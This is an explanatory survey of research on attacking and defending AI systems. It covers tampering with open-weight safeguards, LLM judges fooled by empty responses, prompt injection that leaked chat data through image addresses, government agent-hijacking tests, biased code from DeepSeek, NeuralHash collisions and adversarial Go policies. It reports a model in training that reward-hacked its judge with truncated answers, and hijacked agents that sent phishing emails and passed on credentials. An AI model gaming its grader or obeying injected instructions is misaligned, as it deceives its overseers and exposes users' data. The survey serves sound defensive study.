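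In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) applied this rule to 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. The team came from the research organisation FAR.AI, the University of Waterloo and several other institutions. They used nine attacks, two of which imitated a user fine-tuning on harmless data. For each pair of model and attack, they tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result that stayed within the limit. A judge model scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the answers complied and how specific and convincing they were.

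All 21 models had worst-case scores above 0.74. The most effective attack averaged 0.84 and five others averaged between 0.76 and 0.82, so a developer who blocked only the most effective one would gain very little. Larger models were no safer. Fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples gave the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 a score of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion version.

These scores depend on both whether a model complies and how well it answers. Llama 3 models trained to follow instructions ended up with higher scores than the base models they came from, seemingly because they wrote better answers rather than because of weaker safeguards. When Hossain and colleagues looked at the separate parts of the score and read some of the outputs, they found similar refusal rates in both groups. The judge also did not test whether the answers were correct, so a confident but useless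 answer can score well. TamperBench therefore shows that attackers can remove refusals, but it is much weaker evidence of how dangerous the resulting models are.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

OpenAI measured dangerous abilities more directly before it released the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, access to specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of GPU time, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They played this attacker, using OpenAI's training software on a near-final copy of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two versions.

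The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist questions and laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system or decodes a file.

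They compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below "High" risk in its Preparedness Framework. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI was by then treating a newer closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so o3 was not the most capable model available for comparison.

On OpenAI's internal biology tests, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one test and scored lower on the rest. On four outside tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it roughly matched o3 on average and scored 3 to 5 points higher than the open-weight DeepSeek R1 with a browser. Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding a browser. Neither helped in cybersecurity, where the original model never refused the test tasks and browsing was useful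 only 4% of the time. Training improved the cybersecurity scores only slightly, and every version of gpt-oss stayed below o3. No model, including o3, broke into any of the simulated networks without hints.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the unmodified gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues write that their results contributed to the decision to release the model.

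OpenAI's researchers did not fine-tune the rival open models, so they probably underestimated what those models could do and overestimated how much gpt-oss added. The paper also acknowledges that if each release is compared only with the last, a series of releases could reach a dangerous level in small steps, with no single release looking like a significant advance. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. The attack used the methods and data of 2025, but people will still have the weights when better methods and data exist. Outsiders can attack gpt-oss themselves, but they cannot examine OpenAI's modified versions, which the company kept private.

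### Rehearsing the attack during training

A developer who can't stop people from fine-tuning a model can try to build safeguards that withstand it. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for this called TAR, for "tampering attack resistance", which simulates attacks during training.

They begin with a model that has an ordinary safeguard. To suppress hazardous biology in Llama 3 8B, for example, they trained it to turn its activations on such texts into random noise. Fine-tuning could easily reverse this on its own. They then put the model through a further 750 rounds of training, each with four parts:

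1. Copy the current weights, θ, and fine-tune the copy on hazardous text for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. Calculate a loss, L(resist), that is low if the attack has failed.
3. Find the gradient of this loss at the attacked weights, which shows how to change them so that the attack fails.
4. Apply that change to the original weights, together with a second change that preserves the model's ability on harmless text.

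Over many rounds, this minimises

a × average of L(resist) after each simulated attack + b × L(retain)

where a and b are fixed numbers that set the balance between protection and general ability. L(retain) is the usual prediction loss on harmless text, plus a penalty if the model's activations on that text move away from their earlier values.

The third and fourth parts rely on an approximation. An exact calculation would trace how a small change to the original weights affects all 64 steps of the attack, which is impractical for a model of this size. Tamirisa and colleagues instead treat the attack as a fixed shift. Suppose it moves one weight from 3.0 to 2.6, and the gradient at 2.6 shows that a lower value would reduce the loss. The training then lowers the original weight from 3.0, assuming that the next attack will still subtract 0.4.

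How well the safeguard lasts depends heavily on the choice of L(resist). Tamirisa and colleagues got better results by maximising the entropy of the attacked copy's predictions on hazardous text than by maximising the attacker's loss. When trained to maximise the loss, the model learned to produce an enormous loss in the first few steps of an attack, but the loss then dropped quickly. Maximising entropy pushes the copy towards treating every token as equally likely. Llama 3 has 128,256 tokens, so the highest possible entropy is log(128,256), or about 11.8. In one test attack, the entropy stayed close to this maximum for about 200 steps, three times as long as the simulated attacks.

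To test the result, they attacked the model in up to 26 ways, usually for 500 steps. They measured hazardous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, whose multiple-choice questions cover expert knowledge related to weapons without asking for anything dangerous. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%.

| | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
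| Hazardous knowledge, no defence | 70.5% | 47.8% | 46.4% |
| With TAR, before attacks | 28.1% | 28.4% | 23.6% |
| With TAR, average after attacks | 35.2% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Best other defence, average after attacks | 61.3% | 44.3% | 41.3% |
| General knowledge, no defence | 67.3% | 68.2% | 68.2% |
| General knowledge, with TAR | 54.7% | 56.5% | 60.7% |

TAR gave far stronger protection than earlier methods but lowered general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 percentage points. It was less effective at preserving refusals. After tampering, attacks succeeded about 64% of the time against the TAR model and 73% against one with ordinary refusal training. The TAR model was also noticeably worse at conversation.

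TAR also works best against attacks like those simulated during training. One two-stage attack raised the biology score to 58.7% when Tamirisa and colleagues left it out of training, but only to 29.7% when they included it. They present this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses as testers find them. It also gives attackers a reason to look for methods the developer never simulated.

TAR reliably withstood attacks of 500 steps, though the original version of the paper had reported robustness at 1,000. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that the outcome of a 1,000-step attack varied with the order of the attacker's shuffled examples. Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed this and traced their earlier result to a software fault that made the test attacks reuse shuffling orders from training.

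### Longer attacks and cheaper ones

Attackers have an advantage because a developer must choose a defence before release, while an attacker can study the released weights and then decide how long to train. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, surveyed fifteen defences, including TAR, and found that all were designed for a limited attacker. Some protect the model against small changes to its weights or activations, and others against a short simulated attack. Nothing in these defences maintains the protection once training goes beyond those limits.

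They tested this by attacking six of the defences on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each attack trained the model on 9,000 harmful examples, going through them three times in 3,375 steps, and was repeated at three learning rates (the size of each update). In all 72 runs, the defended model was more harmful at the end than at release. The average increase was 0.372 on the scale from 0 to 1, though the smallest was only 0.022. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model at 0.528.

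The final harmfulness score can be misleading without the model's general ability next to it, as these runs at the highest learning rate show:

| Defence and model | Harmfulness at the end | General ability at release | General ability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Llama 2 7B | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP, Zephyr 7B | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| VAA, Qwen3 8B | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
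| VAA, Zephyr 7B | At most 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

Vaccine, which trains a model to refuse while its activations are disturbed, failed completely, leaving the attacker with a model that was both more harmful and more capable. CTRAP is meant to make harmful fine-tuning destroy the model's general ability, but most of that ability survived. VAA, which trains refusals under disturbed weights, did better. On Qwen3, the attacker recovered some harmful behaviour but lost nearly half the model's general ability. The attack failed on Zephyr, but the defence came with a large loss of general ability, which had started at 0.664 in the undefended model. Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack only once per setting, and they can't rule out that a longer attack would defeat VAA.

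TAR was not among the six, but Hossain and colleagues included it in TamperBench. The developers' released version had a worst-case harmfulness 0.12 lower than undefended Llama 3 8B. Before any attack, it also scored only about 18% on general knowledge, compared with 45% for the undefended model, although 8 points of the difference came from wrongly formatted answers. When Hossain and colleagues built their own TAR models, TAR lowered average harmfulness after deliberate attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and did not lower it on two others. Two other defences reduced Llama's general knowledge score to between 7% and 9%, no better than guessing on a test with up to ten options per question. Attackers could still restore most of the harmful behaviour in both cases.

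Some of these defences do help against a weaker attacker. When Hossain and colleagues limited the attack to 64 steps and made only 2% of the data harmful, a tuned version of the defence Booster cut the harmfulness of the attacked Qwen3 8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence could protect someone who fine-tunes a model on a large dataset without noticing a few harmful examples in it.

An attacker may not need to fine-tune the model. Most harmful requests call for knowledge that the model already has, so the attacker only has to stop it from refusing. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tests two simple methods that involve no training against TAR and against SEAM, a defence that trains a model so that updates that make it more harmful also make it worse at everything else. The table shows success rates on Llama 3.1 8B for two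 sets of harmful requests, using whichever method or combination worked best.

| Model | BeaverTails: no attack | BeaverTails: best attack | AdvBench: no attack | AdvBench: best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 13% | 86% | 5% | 99% |
| SEAM | 2% | 73% | 0% | 96% |
| TAR | 5% | 28% | 4% | 62% |

SEAM gave almost no protection on AdvBench, as expected, because its penalty takes effect only when someone trains the model. TAR gave more protection. The paper's figures for TAR on HarmBench are inconsistent, with the same attack succeeding 33% of the time in one table and 77% in another.

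The attacker in these tests could try up to 96 versions of the stronger method on each request, and one success was enough. With a single version, chosen in advance using other requests, the success rate on AdvBench was still 84% against SEAM but only 30% against TAR. The original TAR might have done better, because Kuo and colleagues trained their TAR models against simulated attacks of 4 to 16 steps, while Tamirisa and colleagues used 64 and found that longer simulations gave better protection. Tamirisa and colleagues had also limited their claims to fine-tuning attacks, which is reasonable for an experiment, but real attackers can use other methods. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, makes the same objection to judging safeguards by harmful fine-tuning alone.

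Kuo and colleagues propose a repair that adds the stronger of their two methods to the attacks simulated in training. It lowered the success rates by 10% to 20%, so many of the attacks still work most of the time.

### Keeping the knowledge out

All of these defences try to suppress something the model has already learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, instead removed texts about hazardous biology from the training data so that the model would not learn the subject. An attacker would then have to teach it to the model, which should take much longer than reviving knowledge still in the weights.

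The filter had two stages. Another language model read 24,453 scientific documents on subjects related to biological threats and listed their key terms. Software then searched the whole training set for these terms, and more than 90% of the training documents passed without further checks. A small classifier could read the rest and decide which to remove, so an ordinary textbook chapter that mentions pathogens might stay in. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

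O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. For the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed everything the keyword search had flagged, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. They saw no loss of ability on subjects outside biology.

A program that always picks the longest answer gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right, so scores on the test can overstate a model's knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version of the test that never shows the model the options side by side, and on this version the filtered models did no better than chance.

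They then fine-tuned the models on the same scientific documents that had supplied the keywords, which matched what the filter had removed about as closely as an attacker's data could. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times what earlier defences had withstood. The comparison with TAR's 500 steps is only rough, since the models, data and batch sizes differ. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles did not restore the knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a trained model's activations on hazardous text.

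O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not a large obstacle in absolute terms. Their attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs. They expect good data to be harder to get than computation, since the WMDP documents and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise. Nobody has measured how good an attacker's data has to be, so their expectation remains a guess.

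When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant scientific abstract in the prompt, the filtered models could still answer questions about it well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and put such text in the prompt. The models were also small and had limited knowledge to begin with. Even the unfiltered one scored just over 50% on the full WMDP biology test. Hossain, Zloczower, Kuo and their colleagues did not test filtering, so their results are not evidence for or against it.

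### Why filtering works for some behaviour and not for other behaviour

Filtering has done much worse at making models polite or cautious. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier projects that removed toxic and other harmful text from the training data, then trained the models to be safe. The filtered models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. Both groups suggested that a model has to be able to recognise harmful behaviour to avoid it.

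That can't be the whole explanation, because ignorance of biology did protect the biology models. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on how much exact information the behaviour requires. To answer a question about a particular virus, a model needs facts that appear in a small share of its training documents, and it can't infer them from the rest if they are missing. Being rude or complying with a request needs no special facts. A model can learn the general pattern from many ordinary texts, and a few examples are then enough to make it behave that way. This fits the evidence but is still a hypothesis.

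Casper and colleagues conclude from the existing studies that filtering can work for whole fields of science or engineering but not for narrower scientific topics. Filtering for narrow topics may fail because a model that knows the rest of a field needs only a little extra information to fill in the gap. They regard cybersecurity as an open question, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

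gpt-oss looks like a counterexample, and Casper and colleagues cite it as a case in which filtering was ineffective. OpenAI had reduced the amount of biology in the model's training data. Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability without that reduction. After they removed the refusals from both, the two models did about equally well on biology tests.

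But OpenAI had only cut several biology datasets by about half. If 1,000 documents explain a technique, halving them leaves 500, which may be plenty. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple behaviour in models of every size they tested, which also suggests that the number of documents left can matter more than their share of the data. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, removed every document their filter flagged and accepted the loss of many harmless ones. OpenAI did apply a separate filter, first built for GPT-4o, to the most hazardous material, but the comparison with o4-mini was not designed to test that filter. The two models may also differ in ways unrelated to biology data. A fairer test would train two otherwise identical models, one with half of the biology texts and one with none, and attack both with the same budget.

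## Manipulating decisions: judges, agents and classifiers

Tampering requires control of the weights, which most people who want to interfere with someone else's system do not have. They can usually supply only some of the system's text or image input, but that can be enough to do damage if software acts directly on the model's output. A harmful answer in a chat window has no effect until a person acts on it, whereas a grade, a command to a tool or a match against a list of banned images can take effect before anyone sees it. Researchers studying such systems therefore measure how often manipulated input changes the decision.

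### Judges that accept empty answers

Language models often judge the work of other models. Angell, Hossain and their colleagues used them to count harmful responses, and developers use them during training. In one common setup, the judge receives a question, a reference answer and a response, and outputs "Yes" if the response matches the reference and "No" if it doesn't. The training software then rewards the model being trained for each "Yes".

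Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, write this verdict as the difference between two of the scores that the judge computes for its next token:

F = z(No) − z(Yes)

F is the score for "No" minus the score for "Yes". The response fails if F is above zero and passes if F is below zero. If "No" scores 2.0 and "Yes" scores 1.5, F is 0.5 and the response fails. Anything in the response that raises the "Yes" score by 0.6 lowers F to −0.1, and the response passes. With a local copy of the model, a researcher can read F directly and see how close a wrong answer came to passing.

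When one of their training runs went wrong, Zhao, Liu and colleagues discovered how easily an LLM judge can be fooled (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). Responses from the model they were training shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The model had learned to write only the opening words of a solution, and the judge kept marking them correct.

They then tested the problem with ten empty responses, some of them stock opening phrases and others just punctuation or a blank. They submitted each one as the answer to about 18,000 questions from five test sets in mathematics and general reasoning. The judges were seven open-weight models from Hugging Face and three closed models reached through APIs. A reliable judge would reject all of the responses. The table shows how often some of the judges passed them, including two that Zhao and colleagues later trained. The last column gives the rate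 for the most successful response on the test set where it worked best.

| Judge | Empty responses passed, average | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM (7B) | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM 32B (retrained) | 0.8% | 5.4% |
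| Master-RM 7B (retrained) | 0.1% | 2.9% |

As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B passed empty responses about five times as often as the 7-billion-parameter version. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of attacks on judge models, traces a weakness in judges to their tendency to solve the question themselves instead of evaluating the response. This tendency is stronger in larger models, which may explain the difference.

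An experiment by Zhao and colleagues fits this explanation. When they left the question out of the judge's prompt, the rate at which Qwen2.5-72B passed empty responses fell from 87.6% to zero on school arithmetic. On open-ended questions it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so solving the question can't be the whole cause. Leaving the question out is also impractical in many subjects, because the judge needs it to interpret the answer. Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a majority vote of five verdicts was no more dependable, lowering the average for Qwen2.5-72B to 50.9% but raising it for Qwen2.5-7B to 40.4%.

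Judges that rank answers can also make mistakes. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the order of the answers influenced the judge's choice, and in which models that output nonsense scored highly on several benchmarks.

### How the retrained judge performed

To repair the fault, Zhao and colleagues started with 160,000 graded responses that another group had published and added 20,000 examples of empty answers. To make these, they had GPT-4o-mini solve questions step by step, kept only the first sentence of each solution and labelled it "No". None of the ten test responses appeared among these examples. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on the combined data and called the resulting models Master-RM.

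The smaller one passed only 0.1% of empty responses. It still agreed with human graders as closely as GPT-4o did, so it was not rejecting everything. Both scored 0.90 on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1.

Most of the improvement seems to come from ordinary training as a judge, not from the added examples. Multi-sub RM, trained from the same 7-billion-parameter base on the original 160,000 examples alone, passed only 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the base model, although the base model also had a different prompt. The added examples made more difference in the worst case, where the rate fell from 11.5% to 2.9%.

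Ten fixed responses are also a fairly easy test. Li and colleagues generated new ones from the judges' next-token predictions and kept those that made F negative. They tested these strings on six general-purpose open judges with four test sets, and in 22 of the 24 combinations, at least one string fooled the judge on more than 90% of the questions. Strings found on these judges also fooled Master-RM on 2% to 10% of questions, depending on the test set, while the original ten had almost never fooled it.

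The tests behind those figures favored the attacker, because an attack counted as successful if any string in the collection worked, and the string replaced the entire answer. When Li and colleagues added the strings to a real but wrong solution, Master-RM never marked it correct. But they had not used Master-RM itself to search for the strings, so an adaptive attack might do better.

They also hardened a judge of their own, Qwen3-30B, by fine-tuning it on the strings they had found, and then used it to train another model on mathematics. With the original judge, 8 of 20 training runs collapsed because it rewarded wrong answers, but none collapsed with the hardened judge. This is stronger evidence of a useful repair than a lower count of flipped verdicts, because it measures the damage a bad judge does.

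### A commercial assistant that leaked conversations

An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or an email account. The model uses a tool by writing a command in a fixed format, which the surrounding software detects and carries out, usually without showing it to the user. Text that controls the model's output can therefore control what the software does.

In *Imprompter*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2024) searched for text that would make an agent leak private information from its user's conversation. In their scenario, an innocent user picks up the text from a prompt-sharing website, or the agent encounters it on a web page. To find it, they ran open-weight models with 9, 12 and 70 billion parameters on their own GPUs and adapted GCG, the gradient search described by Zou and colleagues. Most searches took less than a day. The resulting text looked like gibberish,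 so a user could not tell what it would do.

Getting the model to produce this command was harder than getting it to begin a harmful answer, because the command had to be in exactly the right format and its content had to change with each conversation. The command made the software load an image from the researchers' server, with the private details in the image's address. Loading the image sent the details to the researchers, and the user saw an empty reply.

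On the two smaller local models, the best texts for extracting personal details produced a correct command in 90% to 100% of conversations. Fu and colleagues then tried these texts on two commercial assistants, Mistral's Le Chat and the Chinese service ChatGLM. They did not have either product's weights, but both companies had released similar open models. The table shows the results for 25 conversations containing personal information, with one attempt at each.

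| Assistant | Text used | Correct command | Personal details sent when the command was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le Chat | Plain English | 44% | 48.2% |
| Le Chat | Optimised | 100% | 41.2% |
| ChatGLM | Plain English | 40% | 48.1% |
| ChatGLM | Optimised, first version | 96% | 0% |
| ChatGLM | Optimised, second version | 92% | 63.0% |

Multiplying the two columns gives a rough estimate of the total leak. On Le Chat, it was about 41% of the personal details with the optimised text and 21% with plain English, so the search roughly doubled the leak. It also hid the purpose of the text. The first version for ChatGLM shows why both columns matter, because the assistant loaded the image almost every time but sent nothing personal. Fu and colleagues suspect that ChatGLM was running a model that was larger than the one they had attacked locally and substantially different from it.

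Fu and colleagues told Mistral about the flaw on September 9, 2024, and the company rated it as medium severity. Four days later Mistral stopped Le Chat from displaying images from outside addresses, and the researchers confirmed that this worked. They contacted the ChatGLM team on September 18 and had to try several times to reach it. That team had only just begun work on the problem when Fu and colleagues wrote the paper in October.

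Mistral's repair closed the route by which the data left Le Chat. It did not change the open weights, so anyone who runs them in other software that loads outside images has to block that route separately. Limiting tools in this way also makes an agent less useful, because it can't open web addresses. Meta's assistant was not a suitable target for the experiment because its software already removed any web address that the model generated.

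### Government tests of agent hijacking

An attack can also reach an agent through an email, web page or file that it reads while working. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls this agent hijacking, and it is also known as indirect prompt injection. To measure it, testers give an agent an ordinary task in a simulated workplace, hide an instruction in the data, and check whether the agent carries out the hidden instruction.

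In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times more likely than US frontier models to follow malicious instructions, according to NIST. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on users' login details. The ratio shows which models are easier to hijack but not how often hijacking succeeds, since it could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%.

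CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights on its own machines instead of using the company's API, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The results therefore describe the downloadable models, and DeepSeek's own service could be safer or less safe. The US systems included OpenAI's gpt-oss, which is also open-weight, so the comparison was not simply between open and closed models.

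A newer Chinese model did much better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, describes tests with 31 publicly available hijacking attacks. The tests covered four malicious tasks, with the instruction hidden in emails, calendar events or documents. For each model and each combination of task and hiding place, the testers found the attack that worked best on one set of scenarios, then measured its success on another. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

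Public attacks are the easiest for developers to train against, so CAISI also used an automated system to develop new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of these attacks than the other open-weight models in the test, but fewer than the closed US models. This second test covered only one malicious task and one hiding place, with five runs. The closed models also ran with the filters their developers use in public, while GLM-5.2 ran on CAISI's servers without any filters that Z.ai may add to its own service. The filters may explain some of the gap.

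CAISI tested a local copy compressed to 8-bit weights because Z.ai appeared to serve the same version to its users. It also reproduced two of Z.ai's published benchmark results to check its setup for errors. Z.ai had published no results on agent security. Z.ai released a successor, GLM-5.3, on August 14, according to NIST. The July results may not hold for that model.

### Irrelevant words and less secure code

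A decision can also change without an attack. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, tests whether irrelevant details in a prompt affected the security of the code that DeepSeek-R1 wrote. The researchers used 50 programming tasks and 121 versions of the standing instructions that came before them. Some versions specified whom the code was for, such as a bank, and others added a place or group, such as Taiwan or the Uyghurs. The researchers ran each combination five times, producing 30,250 responses per model.

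Another language model graded the security of the code from 1 to 5. CrowdStrike compared its grades with a person's for 85 responses and found that it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. Without added details in the instructions, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. When the instructions described an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate was 27.2%. This is an increase of about 8 percentage points, or about 43%, though CrowdStrike calls it almost 50%.

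The 27.2% figure is based on only 250 responses, the number collected for each version of the instructions. It represents 68 responses, about 20 more than the baseline would predict. A difference this large would arise by chance in about 3% of comparisons, so three or four would be likely among 120 comparisons even if the words had no effect. The broader pattern is more convincing, because CrowdStrike found significantly less secure code when the instructions mentioned Tibet, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. But CrowdStrike does not report a correction for the number of comparisons.

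In a follow-up, the researchers asked the model for a complete website with user accounts for a Uyghur community. The model built a working site that did not check who was logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page. When the researchers repeated the request, every site had severe flaws, and 35% stored passwords insecurely. Sites for a football fan club also had flaws, though much less serious ones.

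CrowdStrike tested a downloaded copy of the full 671-billion-parameter model. DeepSeek's app and API may add filters or hidden instructions, but this copy had neither, so its behaviour came from the weights and the researchers' prompts.

DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always accepted them. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the researchers could read it. In many of the refused cases, the model had drafted a detailed plan, sometimes with pieces of code, and then replied with a one-sentence refusal. No filter was present to block the finished answer, though a tester using the app might reasonably have blamed one.

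Researchers cannot tell from the weights why the model behaves this way. CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that training the model to comply may have led it to associate certain names with negative qualities, which then affected unrelated work. The model could also have picked up such associations from ordinary text. Deliberate sabotage could produce the same outputs as either of these accidents, so testing more prompts is unlikely to settle the question, though DeepSeek's training data and internal records might.

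CrowdStrike also found largely the same biases, often more extreme, in a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on R1's responses. The biases may have passed to the smaller model through those responses, unless the original Llama model already had them. CrowdStrike advises companies to test coding assistants in the setting where they will use them, because general benchmarks would not include these words.

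### NeuralHash, a model taken from users' computers

Researchers can do the same kind of analysis on a model with unpublished weights if it runs on devices that other people own. In 2021, Apple announced NeuralHash, part of a system for detecting known images of child sexual abuse before users uploaded them to iCloud, its storage service. NeuralHash computed a short code, or hash, for each image on the user's device, and the system compared it with the hashes of known illegal images. Unlike an ordinary cryptographic hash, which changes completely when a file changes slightly, NeuralHash was meant to give similar images similar hashes so that altered copies would still match.

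In *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021) extracted the network from a Mac and rebuilt it in standard research software. To check the result, they hashed 100,000 images and compared the hashes with those from a separately extracted copy, and only one bit of one hash differed.

The NeuralHash network, which has 1.8 million weights, turns an image into 128 numbers. A fixed table combines these into 96 sums, and each sum becomes a 1 if it is above zero and a 0 if it is below. With only three sums, 0.4, −0.1 and 0.7 would give the hash 101, and an attacker could change it to 111 by pushing the second sum above zero. Converting the sums to 1s and 0s hides the gradient, as the rounding defences that Athalye and colleagues broke did, but someone with the weights can calculate the gradient of the sums instead. Athalye also published an early program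 for forcing NeuralHash matches.

Since the real list of hashes was secret, Struppek and colleagues made a stand-in from 20,580 dog photographs. They then tried to alter 10,000 other images so that each one's hash matched that of a dog photograph. This worked for 90.8% of the images, and the changes were often hard to see. An attacker could use such images to get innocent people flagged or to flood the system with false alarms. A government could circulate altered political images to find out who had saved them.

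The experiment made the task somewhat easier than it would be in practice. For each image, the researchers aimed for the closest of the 20,580 hashes, which requires changing the image less than matching one chosen in advance. An attacker would have needed hashes from the real list, which Apple stored on devices only in encrypted form. Small changes to an image could also prevent a match.

The hashes themselves leaked some information. A classifier given only an image's hash identified the correct category out of 1,000 4.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. This reveals little about a single photograph, but someone with all of a user's hashes might learn roughly what kinds of pictures the user keeps.

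Struppek and colleagues considered several repairs. A second hash, computed on Apple's servers by a network that attackers could not obtain, would catch many forced matches, but Apple would need to be able to decrypt the images. Adversarial training might make the network harder to fool. They expected an updated network to remain vulnerable, because anyone with the device could still extract the model and calculate its gradients. They recommended that Apple not deploy the system.

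## The Go program KataGo: repeated attack and repair

KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go, has faced several rounds of testing, while most of the repairs described so far have faced only one or two. Its developer, David Wu, publishes the code and the weights, including those of older versions, and volunteers contribute computing power to its continued training. Between 2022 and 2024, outside researchers found ways to beat the program, Wu changed its training in response, and the researchers beat the new versions too.

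In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to control more of the board than the other. Stones of one colour connected along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board, so a player needs to know how many liberties each group has left.

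### How KataGo learns and chooses its moves

KataGo's network takes a board position, computes a probability for each possible next move, and estimates the chance of winning. The program uses both to search ahead. In each step of this search, called a visit, it follows a promising line of play to a new position and runs the network on it. More visits generally make the program stronger but slower.

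The program learns by self-play, generating its training data from games against itself. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities better match the search results and its predictions of the winner better match the actual outcomes. The improved network then plays the next set of games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) estimate that by 2022 the strongest version was about as good as a top-100 European player without search, and much stronger than any human with a search of 4,096 visits.

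A program trained by self-play can be far better than any human and still play some positions badly. An equally strong opponent should punish weaknesses, and mathematicians have proved that idealised versions of self-play arrive at a strategy no opponent can exploit. But a real network learns only from positions that come up in its own games, and its mistakes affect the data it learns from next. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) examines this second problem in programs of this type.

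### Training an opponent against a frozen copy

To look for such positions, Wang and colleagues trained a second network, the adversary, to beat KataGo. They adapted KataGo's own training method:

1. The adversary starts with random weights and plays against a copy of KataGo whose weights stay fixed.
2. When the adversary looks ahead, it uses its own network to choose its own moves and queries KataGo's network to predict the replies.
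3. The software trains the adversary only on the adversary's moves, so that it learns to beat KataGo instead of imitating it.
4. Once the adversary wins often enough, it moves on to a stronger opponent, first a later version of KataGo and then one that searches more.

This is a grey-box attack. The researchers only queried the network, though they could have used KataGo's weights and gradients. The open release still let them run as many games as their hardware allowed and use older versions as easier opponents.

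The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the adversary was ahead at that point under the scoring rules KataGo used. This worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. The researchers blocked the trick with a fixed rule about when KataGo could pass, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games.

The researchers repeated the training against the patched program, and the new adversary exploited a different weakness. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits. More search helped KataGo only somewhat. At 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

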